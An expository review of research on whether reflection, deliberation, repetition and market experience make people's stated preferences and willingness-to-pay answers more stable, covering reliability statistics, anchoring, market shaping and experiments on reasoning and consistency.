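# Whether deliberation and reflection make elicited preferences more stable

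## What it means for a preference to be stable, and how stability is measured

An elicited preference is one that a person states or chooses in answer to a researcher's question. Governments, health services and companies collect such preferences to act on them, and they usually ask only once. People often answer differently a week later, so a single answer may not be a sound guide. One proposed remedy is to let people think for longer, learn more, or talk it over before they answer. Whether this works depends on what "stable" means and how researchers measure it.

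Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Suppose patient A has more dependent children and has waited longer, patient B would gain more years of life and drank less before the diagnosis, and they are otherwise alike. A participant might pick A on Monday and B on Thursday. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and saw six of the pairs twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, least often when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient and more often when the facts were in conflict. A rate of 20% is substantial, because someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would depart from their own majority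 answer only about a third of the time.

Stability matters to whoever acts on the answers. *A mixed methods investigation of methods of valuing health* (Karimi, 2015) describes how health economists ask people to trade length of life against quality of life. A respondent who considers eight years in full health as good as ten years in some state of illness gives that state a weight of 0.8. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, uses such weights to turn years of life into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and compares treatments by their cost per QALY. If the respondent says six years instead of eight at a second interview, the weight falls to 0.6. A cure for someone with ten years to live is then worth four QALYs instead of two, which halves its cost per QALY. Averaging over many respondents cancels random changes like this, but not a shift that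 everyone makes in the same direction. It also does not help a doctor who has only one patient's answer.

Much of the research measures value in money instead of years. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person says they would give up to get something. The OECD defines contingent valuation as a survey method that asks people directly for their WTP for a hypothetical change, such as a cleaner river, in a good that has no market price. Jorgensen (2023), in *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method*, points out that economists use it because without a market they have no purchases to observe, and without an estimate of value they cannot compare benefits with costs. A choice experiment estimates WTP less directly. Respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in their features and price, and the researcher infers from the choices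 what each feature is worth to them.

### Reflection, deliberation, information and repetition

Karimi follows the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer in distinguishing "reflection" from "deliberation", though people often use the words as synonyms. Reflection is thinking a question over alone, with or without new information. Deliberation is exchanging reasons with other people, usually with balanced information and a facilitator. Information means new facts about the options, which a person can get without discussing them with anyone. Repetition means answering the same question, or a very similar one, several times, so that the task becomes familiar.

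A weekend meeting of citizens combines discussion, a briefing booklet and repeated questioning. If the participants answer more consistently afterwards, any of the three may be the cause. The kidney study gives some idea of how much can change with repetition alone, since its participants had no briefing or discussion. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session to see which of the eight facts about a patient influenced them. Participants whose answers were more stable than the median came to rely on fewer of those facts over the sessions. The researchers could not tell whether these participants had worked out what mattered to them or had grown tired.

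### The senses of stability

The simplest test of stability is to ask the same people the same question again and compare their answers. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, distinguish agreement, which is how close repeated answers are to each other, from reliability, which is how well a measurement tells people apart despite its errors. If every respondent offers to pay exactly £10 more the second time, agreement is poor because nobody has repeated an answer, but respondents keep the same order and the correlation between first and second answers is 1. Jorgensen judges reliability by whether that order is preserved, and by this standard most sound retests of willingness to pay (WTP) score between 0.50 and 0.70, which is moderate.

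For choices between options, researchers count how often the two answers match and allow for chance. If 90% of a sample says yes on each occasion, the two sets of answers would match for 82% of people even if they were unrelated. Kappa coefficients correct for this by subtracting the chance rate from the observed match rate and dividing the result by one minus the chance rate. In this example, a match rate of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

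Internal consistency concerns whether one person's answers fit together. Its best-known test is transitivity. Karimi illustrates it with the codes of the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that grades five aspects of health with a digit each, where 1 means no problem and higher digits mean worse ones. Someone who prefers state 11112 to 21111, and 21111 to 31111, should prefer 11112 to 31111. The middle comparison also happens to illustrate monotonicity, the requirement that more of a good thing or less of a bad one never makes an option worse, because 21111 and 31111 differ only in how bad one problem is. (Psychologists also use "internal consistency" for the correlation between several questions that aim at the same attitude, which is a different matter.)

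Researchers can easily check transitivity and monotonicity in one sitting, but poor answers can satisfy both. Karimi quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that "a person can be consistently moronic in his choices", and describes an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which participants stated how much they would pay for several goods. Their offers were consistent, in that they offered more for better goods and larger quantities, but the general level of the offers depended on arbitrary numbers such as their own social security numbers.

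That experiment points to another sense of stability, in which a preference stays the same when the wording or order of a question changes but the options do not. Karimi reviews evidence that preferences often change in such cases. People rank programmes differently when a researcher describes the same outcome as lives saved or as lives lost. Their rankings also depend on the method of asking. In a choice task, respondents pick programme A or programme B. In a matching task, they state how much B would have to cost for the two to be equally good, and the preference this implies can contradict the one they express by choosing. These effects can be mistaken for change over time. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and the side of the screen on which each patient appeared so that participants would not recognise repeated pairs. This was sensible, but some of the wavering they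 recorded may be a response to the changed layout.

The last measure is stated certainty, which is respondents' own report of how sure they are. It is quick to collect but measures stability only indirectly, since a person can be quite sure in March that they would pay £30 and just as sure in June that they would pay £50. Jorgensen also warns against putting "unsure" at the midpoint of a scale from agreement to disagreement, because that mixes up how certain respondents are with how far they favour paying.

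### Why a change of answer is not evidence of stability

Suppose a man says he would pay £30 a year to protect a wetland, spends a day discussing it with others, and then says £50. The £20 difference measures how much his answer changed over the day, but not whether he would say £50 again. A month later he might repeat £50, return to £30, or go up to £70. To measure how stable his preference is after the discussion, a researcher needs at least two answers given after it.

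Even if his answer stays at £30 all day, the discussion may have turned a guess into a settled view that he will repeat for years. Group averages hide even more, because the mean can stay the same while half the group raises its answers and the other half lowers them. And if his answers are transitive at the end of the day but were not in the morning, he has become more coherent, but only a later measurement can show whether he keeps the new ranking.

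### The intraclass correlation

The statistic that researchers most often use for retests of numerical answers is the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form it is

intraclass correlation = between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + error variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Between-person variance measures how much people really differ from one another, and error variance measures how much one person's answers vary from one occasion to the next. If the between-person share of total variance is 1, all the variation in the data reflects differences between people.

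Suppose that true willingness to pay (WTP) varies across a sample with a standard deviation of £20, so the between-person variance is 400. Each answer also contains an error with a standard deviation of £10, so the error variance is 100. The reliability coefficient is 400/(400+100) = 0.8, which most researchers would regard as good. If deliberation then makes people's values more alike and reduces the between-person variance to 100, the coefficient falls to 100/(100+100) = 0.5. The difference between one person's two answers still has a standard deviation of about £14, but errors of the same size now change people's ranking more easily because their true values are closer together. If deliberation instead drove people apart and raised the between-person variance to 900, the coefficient would rise to 0.9, although each person's answers would be no more stable.

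*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) uses this arithmetic to explain why some of psychology's most dependable experiments are poor at telling individuals apart. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, but that uniformity leaves little between-person variance, which lowers the reliability coefficient. These two meanings of "reliable" can mislead readers of deliberation research. A discussion that moves every participant by the same amount has a highly reliable effect in the experimenter's sense, but that doesn't show whether the participants will repeat their new answers.

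Hedge and colleagues use a version of the formula with another term in the denominator for variance between sessions, which captures any shift shared by the whole sample. If everyone in the first example above also offered £20 more at the second session, the between-session variance would be 200 and the coefficient would be 400/(400+100+200), or about 0.57. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers would still be 0.8. Published coefficients are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers state which version they calculated. The error variance, or the average gap between a person's two answers, is a better measure of whether deliberation makes individuals' answers more stable, and the spread between people is best treated as a separate result.

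### Memory of the first answer

Researchers who use a retest assume that the respondent answers afresh. If she remembers saying £50 and repeats it to save effort or to seem consistent, the coefficient rises although her preference may be no firmer. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite a 1990 experiment in which about 70% of respondents correctly repeated an answer nine minutes later, and about 40% did so after two weeks. Some of those people will have held the same opinion or guessed correctly. Rettig and Struminskaya went back to members of a German online panel after four months, asked whether they remembered their earlier answer, and had them repeat or estimate it. People who said they didn't remember could still get it right through steady opinion or luck, so the effect of memory was measured by how much more often people who said they remembered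 got it right. Some respondents still remembered, but few enough that Rettig and Struminskaya judged the risk of distortion low after four months or longer.

Two weeks therefore looks like a risky interval for a retest. But over a longer interval, incomes, prices and the news change, and a person may have good reason to answer differently. Memory also doesn't always affect the results much. McConnell, Strand and Valdés (1998), in *Testing Temporal Reliability and Carry-over Effect*, modelled repeated contingent valuation answers about sport fishing and attributed the correlation between them to lasting differences between people. Memory may be a particular problem after deliberation, though. Someone who has defended a figure of £50 in front of a dozen strangers will probably remember it better than someone who ticked a box at home, which would make the preferences of people who deliberated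 look more stable than they are.

Jorgensen proposes questioning respondents on only one occasion. Each respondent sees every price as a separate question, in random order, and the researcher checks how consistent the answers are with one another. Because all the answers come from one occasion, the method does not require preferences to stay the same between two dates, but it also cannot show whether an answer lasts.

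### A design that would settle the question

To test whether deliberation makes preferences more stable, a researcher would randomly assign people either to deliberate or not. Everyone in both groups would then answer the same question twice on the same schedule, for instance one week after the deliberation and again four months after that. The researcher would calculate the gap between each person's two answers. If the gaps are smaller in the group that deliberated, deliberation has made the answers more stable.

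Random assignment matters because people who choose to think longer differ from people who do not. In the kidney study, slower responses were associated with slightly less stable answers, even after accounting for how difficult each pair was for that participant. People who were already torn may have taken longer to answer, so this result does not show that thinking makes preferences less stable. The group that does not deliberate matters because answers may become more stable with practice alone, and its results show by how much.

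Two additions to the design are worth the effort. A third arm that receives the briefing materials but has no discussion would separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion. Rewording the question for a random half of each arm at the last measurement would test sensitivity to wording as well as repeatability. Asking the question before the event is optional, because random assignment makes the arms comparable without it, and an early answer gives people something to remember and stick to.

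Keeping people in a study through repeated sessions is hard. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, 404 of these completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. If people whose preferences waver drop out sooner, and do so more in one arm than in the other, the comparison between arms will be biased. Noisy answers also make effects harder to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) shows that, contrary to a common belief, poor retest reliability obscures differences between groups as well as between individuals. A small trial that uses a noisy question and finds no difference between its arms is therefore weak evidence that deliberation has no effect.

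### Pre-existing, constructed and incomplete preferences

How much a more stable answer is worth depends on what one takes a preference to be. If preferences exist before anyone asks about them, an unstable answer is a measurement error. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whom Karimi cites, calls this outlook a "philosophy of articulated values". On this view, the researcher defines the options precisely, makes sure that respondents understand them and have a motive to be truthful, and records the reply. One short interview is usually enough. Deliberation can help by clearing up misunderstandings, and different discussions of the same question should then lead a person to the same answer. The discovered preference hypothesis is a version of this view in which stable preferences exist but people need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them.

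If people construct their preferences while they answer, the question itself helps shape those preferences. In *Constructed preference stability*, Brouwer notes that researchers expect such preferences to be unstable, but that repeated choice and experience have been shown to stabilize them. On the constructed view, deliberation helps form the preference, and an answer that lasts afterwards is a real product of the discussion. But a different facilitator or briefing might have produced a different answer that lasted just as long, so stability doesn't show that an answer is the right one. Instability doesn't show whether preferences are constructed, either. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, a choice experiment that covered three time periods, starts from the observation that preferences may change over time whether or not people construct them.

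A preference is incomplete if the person neither ranks one option above the other nor finds them equally good. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded expected utility theory on the assumption that preferences are always complete, but conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for incomplete ones. *Are preferences over health states complete?* (Shiell, Seymour and colleagues, 2000) suggests that values may start out incomplete and form as people answer, in which case some of what looks like measurement error is people still working out what they prefer. The researchers gave people the same choices between health risks more than once and, according to Karimi, classed about 30% as having incomplete preferences because their answers changed. Critics object that a person with no ranking can still name an option to please the interviewer, then remember it and name it again. Matching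 answers on a retest therefore cannot prove that a preference is complete. Random error can also make a person with a complete ranking look like someone without one. If some preferences are incomplete, a survey that forces a choice will record preferences that nobody holds, and some people may still be unable to rank the options after deliberation and ought to have a way to say so.

Most people probably have settled preferences on some subjects and construct them on others. Fischhoff expects people to have settled preferences about matters that are familiar, simple, uncontroversial and of some consequence to them, and to construct preferences about matters that are complex and new. Health states belong to the second kind, since respondents must weigh five or more aspects of an illness they may never have had. So do many of the public goods that economists ask people to price.

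## Laboratory experiments with repeated choices

If people construct some preferences only when a researcher asks about them, practice may help them settle on an answer. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Charles Plott (1996) made the stronger claim, called the discovered preference hypothesis, that practice brings out stable preferences people already have. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes Plott's view that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice".

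Plott described this process in three stages. At first, people facing an unfamiliar task try to choose well, but they respond on impulse and often contradict themselves. Once they have repeated the task, seen the results and had something to gain or lose, their choices become more systematic and reflect what they want. In the last stage, they also anticipate that other people are choosing rationally, which matters in an auction or a committee, where the result depends on everyone's choices. In a typical contingent valuation survey, people answer only once, nothing follows from their answer and they pay nothing, so they get none of the practice, feedback and incentives that this process requires. If Plott is right, unstable survey answers come from beginners and are poor evidence that people lack stable preferences.

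### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, agree that people's answers become orderly, but argue that this is because a person's first valuation is largely arbitrary and the person keeps later ones in line with it. In the social security experiment mentioned earlier, 55 business students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay up to $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest would pay up to $16. Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a trackball.

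Those students answered only once for each product, so Plott could reply that they were beginners. The next experiment gave people practice, feedback and real money at stake. Ariely and colleagues played 132 students an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. In each of nine rounds, all the students then stated the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. Students who had asked for less than that price were paid it to hear the noise, so it was in their interest to answer honestly. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, against about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, but their averages did not move closer together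 over the nine rounds.

An auction did not remove the effect of the first question either. Ariely and colleagues asked 53 students about either 10 cents or a dollar, then had them bid against one another in eight groups to hear the noise for pay. For the longest noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the groups that started from 10 cents and $2.11 in the groups that started from a dollar. Bids within a group moved closer together in seven of the eight groups, but the 10-cent and dollar groups showed no sign of converging.

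Another of their experiments tested whether the first number matters more than later ones. Forty-four students valued three different noises, each after a question about an amount of money. The amounts were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or in reverse, so everyone had seen all three by the last noise. For that noise, students who had started at 90 cents and had just considered 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 and had just considered 90 asked for 45. If they had treated the numbers as information about the noise, the order should not have mattered.

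But the initial effect is not dependable. Tufano used the same technique with first prices of 5p, 25p and £1.25 and found no significant effect, perhaps because participants answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead of naming a figure. Ian Bateman and colleagues (2008) also found evidence against coherent arbitrariness, in a contingent valuation survey that repeated the same type of question for several goods. Each question proposed one price and then a higher or lower one, a format in which the first price usually influences the second answer. This influence faded with repetition, and they concluded that respondents were learning their preferences, although respondents may just have been getting used to the format.

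### Learning the procedure and learning one's tastes

Jacinto Braga and Chris Starmer (2005) call these two possibilities "institutional learning" and "value learning". Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) explain in *Preference Discovery* that institutional learning is about objective circumstances, such as the rules of an auction, while value learning is about one's own tastes. For example, a seller who is used to haggling may start by asking too much and then learn about the institution by finding that exaggeration only loses sales in this auction. A student who finds the noise easier to bear than expected is an example of value learning. Both kinds of learning can make answers more consistent from round to round, but only value learning is what Plott meant by discovering a preference.

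Experiments with gambles suggest that repeating choices without feedback does little to make them more consistent. Someone may prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £40, but prefer a 20% chance of £40 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the switch violates expected utility theory. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker (2006) in which such violations, known as the Allais paradox, became less common over repeated trials only when participants received feedback. Van de Kuilen later studied probability weighting, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. In that experiment, with 62 participants, people who saw the result of each gamble came closer to taking probabilities at face value, but people who repeated the choices without seeing results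 did not.

These participants had no market price to copy, which supports Plott's view. However, they may have learned how often a 20% chance comes up rather than how much they like taking risks.

Some experiments give participants much harsher feedback. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews experiments in which researchers used participants' inconsistent answers to lead them through repeated cycles of trades, each of which lost them money. Participants soon stopped contradicting themselves, and in some experiments they stayed consistent in new and purely hypothetical tasks. Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results tell us much about ordinary markets, where few people face such trades outside a confidence trick. The results do show that people can learn to be consistent to protect themselves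 from losses, without necessarily learning anything about their own tastes.

### Preference reversals and price gaps in repeated markets

Much of the evidence concerns two inconsistencies. One is preference reversal. Offered an 81% chance of £4 or a 19% chance of £18, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The other is that people's willingness to accept (WTA), the least they would take to give something up, is usually far higher than their willingness to pay for it. Economists often attribute this gap to an endowment effect, in which owning something makes it seem more valuable.

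James Cox and David Grether (1996) had participants value bets in repeated second-price selling auctions, in which the person who asks least sells at the second-lowest ask. According to Loomes and colleagues, preference reversals became less concentrated in one direction over the experiment and, to a smaller extent, less frequent. This looks like participants discovering their preferences, but their asks also followed the prices they had seen in earlier rounds.

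Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, had suggested how this could happen. On their shaping hypothesis, people with vague preferences adjust their valuations towards the market price, even when it carries no information about what the good is worth to them. In a second-price selling auction, the price comes from near the bottom of the range of asks, so shaping lowers most asks. Asks for the long shot have further to fall, because a bet that might pay £18 can be valued much higher than one that can pay only £4. Preference reversals then become rarer even though people have not discovered anything about their own preferences.

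The same mechanism can close the gap between buying and selling values. In a second-price buying auction, the price is near the highest bid and pulls bids up, while in a selling auction it is near the lowest ask and pulls asks down. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) varied the pricing rule in ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. Over repeated rounds, willingness to pay rose and willingness to accept fell when the second-ranked offer set the price, but willingness to pay fell and willingness to accept rose when the ninth-ranked offer set it. How much someone values a mug should not depend on which offer sets the price, so at least part of the change comes from the auction rule.

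Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to Plott. John List (2003) ran a field experiment in a sportscard market and found the smallest gap between buying and selling values among the people with the most trading experience. This comparison can mislead, because people who trade often may have been less attached to their possessions from the start. Experience also does not remove every inconsistency. List (2002) reported that professional sportscard dealers showed a "more is less" effect, in which people value a set of goods less than they value only some of the goods in it, violating monotonicity.

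Loomes and colleagues let the median offer set the price in their 2007 experiment to remove the bias of second-price auctions. Their 175 participants traded the two bets above in groups of five or seven, with six rounds for each auction, and chose between the bets at the end. In the first round, the median asking price for each bet was significantly higher than the median bid. By the sixth round, neither gap was significant. Shaping cannot easily explain this change, since it draws other people towards the median offer but gives the median trader no reason to move. The cause seems to have been something closer to discovery.

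Preference reversals hardly declined. In the first round, judging by selling prices, 49 participants made the usual reversal and 10 made the opposite one, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher. In the sixth round the figures were 42 and 19, so the total rose slightly from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the figures were 39 and 10 at first and 41 and 12 at the end. The same people, in the same markets and with the same practice, became more consistent in one respect but not in another. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversals but further experience produced the opposite kind, which should not happen if people were closing in on their true preferences.

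### Why convergence cannot tell discovery from shaping

Suppose a seller asks £7 for a lottery ticket that is worth £4 to her, and the market price turns out to be £5. She keeps the ticket and misses a gain of £1. She will ask for less in the next round if she learns from the mistake, or if she has only a vague idea of what the ticket is worth and treats the price as a hint. Now suppose she asks £2 and the price is £3. She sells for £1 less than the ticket is worth to her, and both explanations predict that she will ask for more next time.

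*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) shows that this is true in general. A seller loses by asking the wrong amount only when the price falls between her ask and her true value, or equals an ask that was too high. Correcting such a mistake therefore moves her ask towards the price as well as towards her true value. If her true value is £4 but she asks £4.50, and the price is £8, she sells just as she would have by asking £4, so she has no loss to learn from.

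When asking prices in a single market settle near the market price, a researcher cannot tell whether participants discovered their own valuations or copied the price. Retesting them a week later would not help much, because a copied valuation could last just as long as a discovered one.

Researchers can distinguish between the explanations by comparing several markets. If they assign people to markets at random, average true values should be about the same in each. If people discover their true values through trading, the markets' average asks should end up close together. If prices shape people's values, each market should settle around its own early prices, so that asks converge within markets while average asks diverge between them.

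Tufano ran this test with 200 people in 32 markets. Participants stated the lowest payment they would accept to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with a sports drink. Those who asked for less than the median drank it on the spot and were paid the median. Participants had tasted a sample beforehand and repeated the auction six times, so they could learn how much they disliked the drink. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in asks, about what chance would produce in groups of this size. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%. Total variation within markets fell by about half, and variation between them tripled.

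Tufano also fitted a simple equation for shaping:

new ask = old ask + θ × (last price − old ask)

The estimate of θ was 0.77, where 0 means people ignore the price and 1 means they ask for exactly the last price. This is weaker evidence than the drift between markets, since someone who asks for an unusually large amount by accident will probably ask for an amount nearer the middle next time, even if they ignore the price. Tufano notes that Braga and colleagues found no significant tendency to follow prices in their own experiments, so the strength of shaping may depend on the good and the type of auction.

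### Switching off the penalty for mistakes

Isoni and colleagues devised a more direct test, in which they could observe shaping when mistakes cost participants no money. They gave some participants a poor lottery, with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, and others a good one, with a 20% chance of £7 and an 80% chance of £14. They mixed both kinds of owner in one market and added one person with a lottery that paid either £7 or £9. Since nobody could ask for more than their best prize or less than their worst, the median ask always lay between £7 and £9. Owners of the poor lottery, which was worth £3.40 on average, nearly always sold it for much more than that whatever they asked, so they had no losses to correct.

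They raised their asks anyway, from an average of £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In ordinary markets for the same lottery, the average ask fell from £4.25 to £3.83. Owners of the good lottery saw prices that were low for them and lowered their asks, but by less.

The researchers next moved the owners of each lottery into separate markets, where a seller who asked too much could again miss a good sale. Owners of the poor lottery lowered their asks as soon as they heard that they were in a new group, before they had seen any price there. This suggests that they had some sense that their asks had drifted too high. The market price then fell from £5.53 to £4.42 over eight rounds, but stayed above the £3.68 in the markets that had never been mixed. The remaining difference was barely significant, and only in a one-tailed test, so this result needs caution.

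A companion experiment gives firmer evidence that the effects last. Participants all owned a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. Before trading, they predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges, and only the layout of this list differed between participants. For half of them it ran from high to low, with £10 to £14.90 in the middle. For the others it ran from low to high, with £3.10 to £4 in the middle. The first-round price averaged £10.19 in markets where participants saw the high-to-low list and £6.90 in the others. After eight rounds of trading, the averages were still clearly different, at £6.33 and £4.38.

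Neither account fits all of these results. If people had no prior preferences, owners of the poor lottery would have had no reason to lower their asking prices when they joined a new group, and if people discovered exact values, the effect of the list should have disappeared. Isoni and colleagues suggest that people have real but imprecise preferences. A seller may know that a ticket is worth somewhere between £3 and £5 to her, but not exactly how much. A price of £8 or £1 will show her that her asking price was a mistake, and experience will bring her back into the range. No sale within the range feels like a mistake, so an arbitrary cue can determine where she settles. Ariely and colleagues also suppose that people have a range of acceptable prices, and that a choice made inside it becomes a precedent for later ones. If so, practice can correct large errors and make answers repeatable without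 making the exact figure meaningful.

### Tastes that people never learn

Even people with exact and permanent tastes may fail to discover them, because trying something new means giving up something familiar. Delaney and colleagues studied this with 646 online participants, who spent a small budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits in each of 10 or 20 rounds. Bread always earned 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough estimate of it until they bought the fruit. Because the researchers assigned these values, they could check who had discovered them, but the experiment cannot show whether people have stable tastes in real life.

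Participants contradicted their earlier choices less often as the rounds went on. In the 20-round version, 86% bought nothing new in the last three rounds. By then, 89% had tried every fruit that had looked better than bread at the outset, but only 58% had tried every fruit that really was better. About a third of participants had no obvious reason to experiment further but had yet to try at least one fruit worth more than bread, so their choices could have been perfectly stable and still have cost them money.

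Their remaining errors also tended to be underestimates. Someone who overrates a fruit will probably buy it and discover the mistake, while someone who underrates it may never try it. After 20 rounds, participants' beliefs about the fruits they had not tried were about 15 points too low on average. More rounds and a larger budget helped, but fruits that rarely appeared were especially likely to remain untried. Many public goods are hard to sample in this way. For example, people can't try out a restored wetland for a week before valuing it.

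### Whether experience protects against the other options on offer

People's choices between two options often depend on what else is available, although a person who has discovered a preference between them should not change it because a third appears. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the option that is now in the middle more popular. In the attraction effect, adding an option slightly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular. Psychologists have usually explained such context effects by saying that people construct their preferences as they compare the options, and have expected the effects to fade once preferences are stable.

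Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, had online workers choose between small counting jobs. One job might be to count shapes among 12 objects four times, and another to count them among 16 objects three times. Sometimes there was a third option, such as 24 objects twice, which made the 16-object job the middle option. In one block of trials participants had to do the job they chose, so they could learn whether they minded extra rounds more than crowded screens. In another block they only chose. The researchers varied the order of the blocks to compare people who had experience of the jobs with people who did not. Of the 199 who finished the first experiment, 159 counted accurately enough to be included.

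Context effects still appeared among people who had experience with the jobs, but they were reversed. An added job tended to make the job it would normally have helped less appealing. Liu and Trueblood suggest that participants had learned how much weight to give to the number of objects and the number of tasks, but still compared the jobs with one another each time they chose. Someone can therefore learn what matters to them and still answer differently when a researcher changes the list of options.

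## Laboratory experiments on thinking longer and giving reasons

Several laboratory experiments suggest that asking people to think harder before they answer makes their preferences less consistent. The most direct test is in Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (2009), where 32 undergraduates rated how attractive they found 12 Chinese characters. About 50 minutes later, they rated eight of the same characters again, mixed with four new ones. The researchers told half the students to think very hard about each character and find clear reasons for liking or disliking it, and the other half to go by their first impression. They call the first method deliberation, but the students thought alone, so it is reflection in Goodin and Niemeyer's sense.

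Students marked their ratings on an unnumbered line, which the researchers scored over a 50-point range. The researchers measured inconsistency as the average gap between a student's two ratings of the same character. This gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation larger among students who looked for reasons. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis then repeated the comparison with other things to rate.

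| What students rated | Number of students | Average gap after thinking hard | Average gap after a first impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Apartments described by nine facts | 90 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Apartments described by three facts | the same 90 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The jellybean experiment also had a group with no instructions about how to decide. Their average gap was 3.4 points, close to that of students who went by first impressions, so thinking hard seems to have reduced consistency, rather than quick answers improving it. The paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and students who thought hard were no better at telling good paintings from bad ones.

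Two limitations call for caution. Students who "thought hard" about a character took 4.6 seconds on average in the first session, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others, so neither group thought for long. The measure also does not account for how widely people spread their ratings. Someone who uses the whole line will show larger gaps than someone who stays near the middle, even if both keep the characters in order equally well.

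The statistical evidence is weak too. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if thinking hard had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the value is below 0.05. The main tests in the five experiments all gave values between about 0.03 and 0.05. When experiments have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about one significant result in nine should fall between 0.025 and 0.05. Five such results suggest that the true effect is smaller than these experiments imply, or that less favourable results went unpublished.

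### How reasons could make answers waver

As Sen remarked, poor judgement can be perfectly consistent. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis therefore argue that thinking makes a person's ratings inconsistent only if it makes the weight the person gives each feature vary from one occasion to the next.

Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, looked for this change in how people rated faces. One experiment used 64 cartoon faces that differed in six features, such as whether the nose was straight or crooked, and another used 60 college yearbook photographs. Half the participants thought about why they liked each face before rating it. The researchers then estimated from the ratings how much weight each person gave each feature. The weights were more variable and less consistent among people who had thought about their reasons.

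Practice without giving reasons seems to have the opposite effect. Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine (2003), in *Featural processing in face preferences*, had students rate the same faces in several rounds and found that only the features that mattered most to each student gained influence. This resembles the kidney study, in which participants with more stable answers came to rely on fewer facts.

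Varying weights would do more harm when there is more to weigh. Suppose that a person rates an apartment by adding up its good features and subtracting its bad ones, each multiplied by a weight, and that every weight varies independently between occasions with a standard deviation of s. The difference between two ratings of the same apartment then has a standard deviation of

s × √(2 × number of features)

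This is about 2.4s for three features and 4.2s for nine. Anything that increases s will therefore add more inconsistency to the rating of a complicated apartment than to that of a simple one. The apartment results fit this pattern, although the difference in the effect of thinking hard between simple and complicated apartments had a p-value of 0.06.

In their last experiment, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis asked all 93 students to think carefully about Chinese characters, but varied what they considered. The average gap was 5.6 points for students who considered only symmetry, 6.8 for those who found their own reasons and 7.3 for those who considered five features. The groups took about the same time, so the number of considerations seems to have mattered more than the time spent. But symmetry alone is easier to judge than beauty, so people might be expected to judge it more consistently.

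### Reasons and later regret

Earlier experiments had found that giving reasons moves people's preferences away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained their choice of university major. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports that the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had not explained their ratings and only 0.11 for those who had. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, those who analysed their reasons also moved away from expert opinion.

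Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted the objection that disagreeing with an expert about jam does no harm, and tested whether people came to regret their own choices. They showed 43 female students two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All of them then rated the posters and, as an unexpected gift, picked one to take home while nobody was watching. Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 chose an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

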